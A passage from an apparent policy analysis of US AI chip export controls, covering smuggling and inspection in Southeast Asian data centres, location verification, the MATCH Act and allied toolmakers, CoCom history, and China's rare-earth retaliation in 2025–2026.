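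Lenders and investors reacted next. The Straits Times reports that the data-centre companies DayOne and Firmus paused plans to list their shares, and that AirTrunk postponed a $1.5 billion fundraising. A banker in Kuala Lumpur whose employer had suspended new deals expected the industry to need three to six months to understand its position. A former manager of one Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

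Other people close to the industry expect less damage. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026), analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank said that Malaysian builders work mostly for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that demand should shift towards American tenants. A state official in Johor, which has about 60% of the country's data centres, expected delays but no widespread cancellations.

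Part of the disagreement is over how much of the capacity serves Chinese AI. Industry and government sources estimate that ByteDance leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor. But a person familiar with DayOne, one of the largest operators, said that TikTok used its facilities for ordinary processors, which the rule doesn't restrict. A ranking system for TikTok might also qualify for the recommender exemption. The share of Johor's capacity that ByteDance leases is therefore a poor guide to how much it could lose.

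The Malaysian government can't settle the question yet because it doesn't know who the tenants are. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the ministry had no details from operators about their Chinese customers (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The government plans to make operators disclose how many US-controlled GPUs they import, and has told them not to serve companies on the new American blacklist. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many provide only the building, power and cooling for someone else's servers and may not know who uses the chips.

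### Inspections and customer checks

BIS had eight officers stationed abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026. Even 20 would be few for the whole world, since Malaysia alone had 55 data centres operating in November 2025. Officers can inspect only a sample, so they need good information about where to go.

An inspection can also fail. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in December 2025, when the real ones had already gone to China, and Sun lied to the Commerce Department officer who came to inspect them. Counting boxes and reading labels may therefore reveal little unless the inspector can also confirm that the machines are genuine and working.

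Smuggling can be profitable enough to justify the risk of a fine. According to Epoch AI, chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a broker's gross profit is a third to a half of the sale price. At those margins, the maximum fine of twice the transaction's value outweighs the profit only if the broker expects at least a 17% to 25% chance of paying it. Epoch AI's median detection rate is also 25%, but that includes smuggling found by newspapers, which doesn't always lead to a fine. A shell company abroad may also have no money left by the time BIS finds it. Prison is probably the stronger deterrent for anyone within reach of an American court, since conspiring to violate the export law carries a sentence of up to 20 years.

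The resale price also shows that smuggling doesn't cancel the effect of a control. A Chinese company that pays double for its chips can afford fewer of them and doesn't get the maker's normal support.

Customer checks cost the government less because sellers do the work. Under the November 2026 rule, a chip supplier has to obtain a data centre's records on its tenants, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each tenant. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

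This will work best with large suppliers that want to stay in good standing with BIS. It works less well if the people running the sale are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. It also requires information that many Malaysian operators have never collected. Some will start collecting it, and others may drop their Chinese tenants because refusing them is easier than investigating them. Tim Fist forecasts that the rule will cut China's 2027 compute additions roughly in half. He seems to assume a good deal of such caution, since BIS has too few people to audit the tenants itself.

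### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also report where it is. In the most common proposal, a trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

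distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 450 kilometres away. That rules out China, since even the southern island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip.

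The method would detect a dummy server that might deceive a warehouse inspector, because the dummy has no genuine key to sign with. It could also have shown sooner whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 GPUs were in the region. But it requires the chip to be online, so the authorities have to decide what to do about one that stops replying, which might be smuggled, broken or switched off. It also can't detect renting, because it would show that a chip is in Johor but not that the chip is training a model for a company in Hangzhou.

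The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a check on advanced chips before export, using software, firmware or hardware. Exporters would have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also have studied whether to require more security features later. The version cleared on 3 December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill may differ in detail.

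Even a strict version would work mainly on chips that have not yet left the factory. It would not cover the hundreds of thousands already smuggled into China unless their users installed an update that reported them, which they have strong reasons not to do.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), saying it would require untested and possibly infeasible mechanisms and reduce foreign customers' trust in American chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made a similar argument about security in August 2025, writing that back doors and kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip to which the government held a key and in which researchers found serious flaws.

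Reber's argument is strong against a switch for disabling chips remotely but weaker against a location check. Any added feature can contain mistakes, but a location check needs no control over the chip's work. Nvidia undercut the claim that such checks are infeasible when it confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. It offers the software to customers as an option but still opposed a legal requirement. A voluntary tool helps honest owners keep track of their equipment, but smugglers will leave it off.

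For years Nvidia also disputed that there was much smuggling to track. Huang said there was no evidence of chips being smuggled to China, and once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a pocket. The Super Micro indictment made this position hard to defend. Nvidia's defenders reply that it may have lacked verified evidence and can't follow every product after a sale. In November 2026, after Huang's resignation and the new rule, the company told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five newly controlled countries as a safeguard.

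### The Remote Access Security Act

American export law was written for goods that move. When a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is, so BIS has had to control the rental indirectly, through the sale that put the chip there. This gives BIS the most power over operators who still want to buy chips. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after the rule needs a permit for the change of use. Under the rule, a data centre that was already serving them and ignores the February deadline faces restrictions on its future purchases. An operator content with its existing chips might accept that risk, at least for the two or three years before they become outdated.

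The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS require a licence before a foreign user of concern uses a controlled chip over a network, wherever the chip is. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The law could in principle also cover data centres inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. For future rentals, BIS would no longer have to defend its disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

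It would not show BIS who the users are. A cloud provider can see a customer's name, payment details and number of chips in use, but a Chinese developer can rent through a company registered elsewhere. Probably only the provider or another government has the records that would expose this, and most of those records are in countries where American officials have no power to demand them.

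## Getting allies and transit countries to apply the controls

American officials need other governments' help in applying the controls, as well as in getting tenants' records. The Netherlands is home to ASML, Taiwan to TSMC, and South Korea to two of the three main HBM makers. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes etching and coating machines for chip factories. The United States has large toolmakers of its own (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), but if they stop selling to China, their customers there can often buy from other suppliers.

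### When one supplier stays out

Under the cost formula from the theory of economic coercion, export controls can do much less damage when a major supplier country doesn't join them. Suppose American companies receive 40% of China's spending on a type of tool and Japanese companies another 40%, with σ again equal to 3. If only the Americans withdraw, the effective cost to Chinese factories rises by 29%. If the Japanese withdraw too, it rises by 124%. Most of the damage therefore depends on Japan's decision, but Japan has a strong reason to stay out because its companies would pick up many of the orders that the Americans lost.

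A country that controls an indispensable machine can do more on its own. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP credits this policy with still preventing China from making 5-nanometre chips at scale.

Chinese factories turned to the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. The best, called immersion models, put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Engineers can use them to make fairly advanced chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by exposing each layer several times. According to the committee, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV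 machines, more than twice as many as in late 2023. The method is expensive, and industry insiders think only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

A chip toolmaker's sales in China can grow without its home government undercutting the controls. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from 24% to 43% in a year, as Fortune (2023) reported, but the growth came from less advanced machinery that the American and Japanese restrictions did not cover.

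### Consensus, quiet deals, compulsion and rewards

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the formal body for coordinating such controls. Its 42 member countries maintain common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. They adopt changes by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block any addition. Each member also decides for itself which exports to license. China and Taiwan are not members.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore made a separate deal in January 2023 and never published its terms. Japan announced its part that March, adding 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from July. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the industry minister presented the new controls as a complement to Wassenaar. He said that Japan was not following the American measure and had no particular country in mind, and that exports would continue where officials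 saw no risk of military use. Verdict reports that a Japanese official spoke more bluntly to Reuters, describing "an odd discomfort" with American rules that named China when controlling the item was enough.

The secrecy helped both governments avoid an open break with Beijing. It also left each free to write a different rule, and the differences persist. The table draws on TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

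| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools restricted | Many tools for advanced processors and memory, with stricter rules for certain companies and factories | EUV machines and the more advanced immersion DUV machines | 23 types, including lithography, etching and cleaning tools |
| Servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories | Prohibited for American toolmakers | Allowed | Allowed |

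Washington has also used compulsion, sometimes successfully. In October 2023 it claimed authority over exports of two older ASML machine models to advanced Chinese factories because the machines contained American parts, however few. The Dutch did not yet control these models, but in September 2024 they put both under their own licensing system, and ASML began applying to The Hague for permission instead of Washington.

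The threat of compulsion can itself be a bargaining tool. In October 2024 the House committee wrote to the Japanese embassy to demand stricter controls. The Asia Business Daily's *US House China Committee Pressures for Stricter Semiconductor Regulations Targeting Japanese Companies* reports that the letter mentioned American penalties and the loss of American chip subsidies. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. Korean companies told their government that they were at least relieved to know the final terms, according to The Asia Business Daily.

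Even a cooperative ally can miss a violation. TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in what looked like an ordinary order for Sophgo's own products. The House committee says Sophgo then diverted them to Huawei.

South Korea has another reason to cooperate. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory in China, in factories that need American tools and spare parts. In 2023 BIS gave both companies open-ended permission to import them. It withdrew that permission from the end of 2025, replaced it with annual licences, and approved the first ones for 2026. BIS said it would license what the existing factories needed to keep running but would not allow them to expand or upgrade.

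An annual licence gives Washington a chance each year to make demands of Seoul. But refusing one would harm US interests, because a stoppage would worsen the worldwide memory shortage and send customers to Chinese competitors. The companies know this, so the threat of refusal is probably more useful for preventing upgrades than for winning large concessions.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require the administration to close the gaps between American and allied rules. Eastland reported that the act and the other two chip bills changed little before lawmakers cleared them for the defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 5 December 2026. The final text was not yet public, so earlier versions are the best guide to the details.

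Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction in a bill. One would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. The other would restrict a wider range of equipment for all the factories of five companies: SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. An earlier version also included a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, but the House committee handling the bill dropped it.

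The April version of the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the timetable most clearly. Officials would have to start talks with allies at once and identify the most important tools and factories within 90 days. After 240 days, they would have to certify that every supplier country had adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. The Senate version gave 150 days with a possible 90-day extension, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Hindustan Times puts the allies' deadline at eight months, which fits either the House deadline or the Senate deadline with its extension.

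If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the foreign machines directly, or restrict the American components inside them. ASML would find the second method hard to resist, even with its government's backing, because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the American ones could be lifted, but they would return within 60 days of a finding that the ally had weakened its own. The House version would expire after five years.

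The bill's rules on servicing may matter more than its ban on sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But the machines need calibration, parts and software updates, and without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Stopping maintenance would therefore hurt these factories sooner than a ban on new machines, which would barely affect them for years.

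Eastland reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule, so that ASML and its competitors would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. How much that helps them depends on how officials judge the applications. The Senate bill had also required licences for servicing, but with a policy of denying them. The House version applied the same presumption of denial to servicing as to sales. If the final text does the same, the change could make little difference.

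### What the toolmakers and their governments want

ASML received between 29% and 33% of its 2025 revenue from China, depending on the source, and expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. His revenue figure probably includes lost machine sales, because it seems too large for servicing alone. Fourteen percent of ASML's 2025 revenue is about €4.6 billion, while IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of service revenue at risk as $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

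Tokyo Electron depends more heavily on China, which provided 34.1% of its revenue in the year to March 2026. TrendForce reports that the company gained from the removal of the countrywide ban because it sells cryogenic etching tools. It could still lose orders and maintenance work from the Chinese chipmakers that the bill singles out. In July, TrendForce considered it uncertain whether Japan would adopt the American lists of companies and tools.

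The Dutch government accepts controls on sensitive technology but wants to decide on licences itself, case by case. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the US "is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. On 4 December Sjoerdsma said the servicing concession had not changed the government's position. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* reports that if the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch will look for ways to counter its application.

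Other Europeans have sided with the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The White House has told the Europeans that the bill is Congress's idea. But Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's main sponsor, refused when Politico asked whether he would amend it to protect European industry.

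Supporters have a good case that the present arrangement is unfair, because American toolmakers lose work in China that their Dutch and Japanese competitors are still allowed to do, sometimes in the same factory. Moolenaar adds that Beijing will eventually use ASML's machines to build an industry that pushes ASML out of the market. But Hindustan Times argues that Chinese sales pay for much of the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead, and that a broad ban would tighten supplies of the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances.

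The Dutch could in theory retaliate by withholding ASML's machines, which American chipmakers can't replace. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Prime Minister Rob Jetten would not tell reporters whether the government might use this as leverage, but said it had to be ready for anything. Withholding the machines would hurt ASML itself and its largest customers, so a legal challenge or a joint European response seems more likely. ASML may also have to choose between American law and new Chinese decrees that penalise companies for obeying foreign sanctions.

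### What CoCom achieved

The United States and its allies ran a much larger embargo during the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris from 1950 until 1994 and eventually had seventeen members: Japan, Australia and most of NATO. It had no treaty, but its members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology. A government needed every other member's consent to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar, CoCom's successor, gives its members no such veto over each other's exports.

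The United States used pressure and rewards to build the system. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc. Presidents kept waiving the penalty because cutting off an ally would have done more damage than the sale. The committee also had trouble keeping its rules consistent. After the Korean War began, members applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the stricter list in 1957 and others followed.

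The closest precedent for the MATCH Act is the pipeline dispute of 1982. The Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and extended its controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to companies using American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and some ordered them to fulfil their contracts. The administration lifted the sanctions after five months. ASML depends more on American parts than those companies did, so compulsion is more likely to work now, but the political objection is almost the same.

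Companies also evaded CoCom's controls. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet navy's shipyards with milling machines and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export licences by describing the machines as simpler models. Congress later barred both companies' products from the American market for several years. It is uncertain how much the sale helped the Soviet navy, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

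Studies of CoCom's effect disagree, partly because nobody knows how the Soviet economy would have done without it. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968) concluded that the broad early embargo did little to slow Soviet growth. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) found that the committee worked best when Washington kept to a fairly narrow list and held its own companies to it. Discipline weakened in the 1970s, when the United States itself requested many exceptions. The comparison with 2026 is uncomfortable for Washington, which is asking the Dutch to give up sales of older machines after approving hundreds of thousands of H200s for China. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that export controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985.

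Far fewer companies can make an advanced lithography machine today than could make a good computer or machine tool in 1980, so a small group of governments could enforce a chip embargo on China. But those governments have more reason to resist one than they did in the Soviet case, because China provides a fifth to a third of the revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron, while the Soviet Union was a minor customer for Western industry.

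### The countries in between

Since November 2026, the United States has required licences for most advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These countries have no monopoly over tools or advanced chips, but the United States wants them to stop chips from moving on to China and to find out who is using the ones that stay.

These countries gain investment, construction work, electricity sales and computing power for their own companies, though a finished data centre employs few people. Chinese customers pay for much of this. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, a project worth more than $2.5 billion. TikTok, which ByteDance founded, has also announced large data-centre investments in Thailand and Brazil. A host government that helped Washington identify Chinese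 tenants could therefore lose some of its largest investors.

Malaysia has moved furthest towards the American position on smuggling. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting, transshipping or transiting American AI chips. The requirement applies to chips that leave the country, so it doesn't affect the renting of chips that stay there. That October Malaysia signed a trade agreement promising closer cooperation on export controls.

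Singapore has relied on its own criminal law. In February 2025 it arrested nine people and charged three with fraud, alleging that they had deceived suppliers about where servers would end up. Singapore says it has no obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it objects to companies using it as a base for deception. Prosecutors can therefore act against a buyer who lies to Dell or Super Micro, but would find it harder to prosecute one who openly rents the same servers to a Chinese company.

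In Indonesia, American and local interests conflicted even without any smuggling. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for a data centre whose customer was a Shanghai AI company. The deal gave Indosat a large customer and the server maker a sale, and it appeared to be legal at the time, so Indonesia had little reason to stop it.

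Washington has offered the Gulf states a clearer bargain. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to tighten its safeguards against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

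The Gulf governments control the companies that want the chips and can afford to pay for American goodwill, so they can offer commitments that Malaysia can't easily make for its many private operators. The arrangement still has risks for Washington, because a very large campus abroad gives its host some leverage. Nobody can move five gigawatts of data centres if relations sour. Southeast Asian governments have received new licence requirements without a comparable promise of supply, which gives them less reason to bear the cost of checking tenants.

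### Chips in return for verified limits

Some researchers propose making this kind of bargain a general arrangement. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. It proposes that member states regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud services to stop non-members from undercutting members. Countries would have a reason to join because members would have access to chips that non-members could be denied.

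Such an agreement needs a way to check what members do with their chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, suggests that chips could occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare these with the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is about

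1 − (1 − f)^n

If 500 of a data centre's 10,000 chips were misused, checking 60 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The small sample makes inspections affordable. But the calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, and it assumes that the operator can't forge fingerprints. A country could comply perfectly at its declared sites while using a secret stock of chips, such as smuggled ones, elsewhere.

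The history of Atoms for Peace raises another objection. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A member of a chip agreement could likewise build up its computing power under the rules and then leave. But chips become outdated within several years, so losing access to new ones would hurt more over time than losing access to a new reactor.

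Members would also have to trust the United States to keep supplying chips. The US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's chip allowances four months after publishing them, so a government asked to open its data centres to inspectors would want assurance that the promised chips would still arrive after the next American election. A treaty could provide more assurance than a BIS rule, but it would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate.

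## How China retaliates and what retaliation has achieved

A government that imposes chip controls, or joins another country's, has to expect China to respond. Chinese companies refine about 90% of the world's rare earths and make 95% of its permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by Investing News Network (2026). Electric motors, disk drives, missiles and chipmaking machines need these magnets. They cost little compared with the products that contain them, but a carmaker that runs out can't finish its cars.

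### Licences and bans on minerals

China's basic tool is the export licence, which works much as it does in the United States. Once the Ministry of Commerce lists an item as dual-use, exporters must get permission to export it and explain who will use it and how. In 2023 the ministry listed gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses, and in April 2025 it listed seven rare earths. China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025) gives the processing time for an application as 45 days. Officials can slow or speed up supplies by asking applicants more or fewer questions, without announcing a ban or a concession.

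Beijing also learns from licensing who depends on what, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. Morgan Lewis' *Recent China Export Control Actions Signal Active Enforcement for Rare Earths* (2026) reports that Chinese exporters now ask foreign buyers for much more detail about their customers and products, some of which the buyers consider confidential.

Beijing can also target a single country. In December 2024 it barred dual-use exports to American military users and, in principle, all sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also ordered stricter checks on graphite, as Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* sets out. The ministry cited national security, but the notice named only the United States and came one day after BIS had restricted HBM. Of all China's mineral controls, this one is most clearly a response to chip controls.

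Minerals are at least as easy to divert as chips. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply after the ban, although neither country is a large producer. China has since stepped up enforcement. According to Morgan Lewis, authorities in Dalian detained two Japanese employees of a large company in May 2026 on suspicion of smuggling, reportedly of rare-earth items. In June, a Chinese optics company disclosed that customs police had placed its chairman under "compulsory measures" over germanium lenses allegedly declared as ordinary glass. Since 1 July the ministry has invited the public to report violations, including sending goods through third countries and agreeing to a foreign government's on-site checks without permission.

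### Rules for goods made outside China

On 9 October 2025 the ministry extended its licences to goods made abroad. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, shows how the rule works. It covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, the pieces of metal that chip factories use to coat silicon with thin films. A foreign company that exports one of these needs a Chinese licence if

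value of listed Chinese rare earths ÷ value of the item ≥ 0.1%

A Japanese company exporting a $500 motor would need Beijing's permission if the listed rare earths in it were worth 50 cents. American law generally exempts foreign goods sold to China if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of their value, although the threshold is zero for some chipmaking machines. Another clause in the Chinese rules covers foreign goods made with rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American tools.

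Under the rule, Chinese officials would normally refuse foreign military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by such companies. They would decide case by case on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller or memory chips with at least 256 layers, and on items for AI research with possible military uses. This would have given them some say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and the companies that equip them.

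Each seller in the supply chain would have had to declare to the next how much of the item's value came from the listed rare earths. Many manufacturers don't know this about the parts they buy. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls the notice the ministry's first detailed interpretation of its powers outside China. The tests for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended them before then, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them in a German or Japanese factory.

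### Lists, investigations and refusals to buy

China keeps several lists of foreign organisations. Its export control list bars sales of dual-use goods to the companies named and forbids people in any other country to pass them such goods made in China. The Unreliable Entity List can restrict trade and investment more generally. In October 2025 Beijing used it against TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and has examined Huawei's (Geopolitechs, *China's new restriction on rare earths*, 2025). A separate countermeasures list can prohibit organisations and individuals in China from doing any business with the target.

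A procurement ban stops government agencies from buying a company's products. It is easy to impose but matters only if the company has government customers in China.

Competition law is more useful against chip companies, because large mergers often need Chinese approval even when neither company is Chinese. In December 2024, a week after the new American controls, China's market regulator opened a case against Nvidia over conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. It announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. A month later it opened a case against Qualcomm over another acquisition. The regulator presented both as ordinary competition cases, so the evidence that they were retaliation is their timing. But the White House treated such cases as part of the dispute, and said after the Busan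 summit that China would end its investigations of American chip companies.

Beijing can also tell Chinese companies not to buy chips that Washington has cleared for export. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced the H20's return, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The next month officials steered state-backed projects away from it, and customers cancelled many contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. When Washington approved the H200 in December, officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered requiring buyers to show that they were also investing in Chinese chips.

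Beijing's main reason for these refusals is probably to promote Chinese chips, not to retaliate. But the refusals also weaken Washington's bargaining position, because allowing China to buy a chip is a small concession if Beijing won't let its companies use it. The policy also hurts Chinese developers. A manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud told Reuters that the country's leading models still relied on Nvidia for training.

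Since April 2026 Beijing has also been able to punish companies for obeying foreign law. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026) explains that Decree 835 allows action against anyone who helps carry out foreign measures that China considers an improper use of jurisdiction. Those measures can include American export controls. Decree 834 covers the security of supply chains. China's first uses of Decree 835 concerned European investigations of the scanner maker Nuctech and the retailer JD.com.

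### The magnet shortage of 2025

China's most effective retaliation began as a response to tariffs, not chip controls. President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country on 2 April 2025. Two days later China raised its tariffs on American goods and required licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The ministry cited national security and applied the requirement to all destinations, but the timing means it was almost certainly retaliating for the tariffs. The licences can't have been a response to the H20 restriction, because Washington didn't tell Nvidia about that until 9 April.

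Approvals came slowly, and China's magnet exports in May were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week that month and blamed a shortage of magnets. Suzuki suspended production of the Swift in Japan. European car-parts makers said in June that officials had approved only about a quarter of their applications and that several production lines had shut down. It is unclear how far Beijing intended these stoppages, since a new licensing system with hundreds of applications would probably have been slow anyway.

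American and Chinese negotiators agreed in Geneva in mid-May to cut tariffs, and China promised to suspend or remove the countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. Each government soon accused the other of breaking the deal. Washington complained that China was slow to issue rare-earth licences, and it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. On 2 June the Chinese commerce ministry said that the software restriction and new American guidance on AI chips were among the actions that had undermined the Geneva agreement. By then the two governments were openly treating chips and minerals as parts of the same dispute.

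The United States and China reached a new framework on 11 June, after two days of talks in London, according to CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*. The United States lifted the software restriction in early July, and less than two weeks later Nvidia announced that H20 licences would follow. Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, both linked that decision to rare earths. Lutnick said the administration had included the H20 in the deal over magnets.

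### The October rules and the Busan truce

The calm lasted until the end of September, when BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced its controls on foreign-made goods, which copied the rule's 50% ownership test, along with licence requirements for five more rare earths and restrictions on refining equipment and battery materials.

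China's commerce ministry described the October measures as a normal improvement of its export controls, not as retaliation. But in a statement on 12 October, it also complained at length about American restrictions imposed since the Madrid talks, including the Affiliates Rule, which it said affected thousands of Chinese companies. Rules this detailed must have taken longer than ten days to draft, so Beijing had probably prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them.

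Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and controls on critical software. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce of about a year. China suspended the October controls and its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also removed some American companies from its lists, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China Moves to Implement Commitments Under Trade Deal with U.S* (2025). Washington reduced tariffs and suspended the Affiliates Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the rule was suspended in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions.

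The two sides described the result differently. JD Supra's *US Trade Deal with China Update* (2025) reports that China would issue general licences, which can cover many shipments to a customer, for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The White House said this amounted to removing the controls China had imposed since 2023. But Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" on Rare-Earth Export Controls* notes that the April 2025 licensing requirement stayed in force, as did the ban on sales to American military users. A year later, Washington still said China had not kept its promise to ease rare-earth supplies to American companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Sky News Arabia.

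### Measured retaliation in 2026

On 8 June 2026, less than a month after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and dozens of other companies to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Two weeks later, China put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and barred its government agencies from buying the products of 46 others. The Straits Times' *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* reports that a ministry spokesperson said the measures responded directly to the Pentagon's additions.

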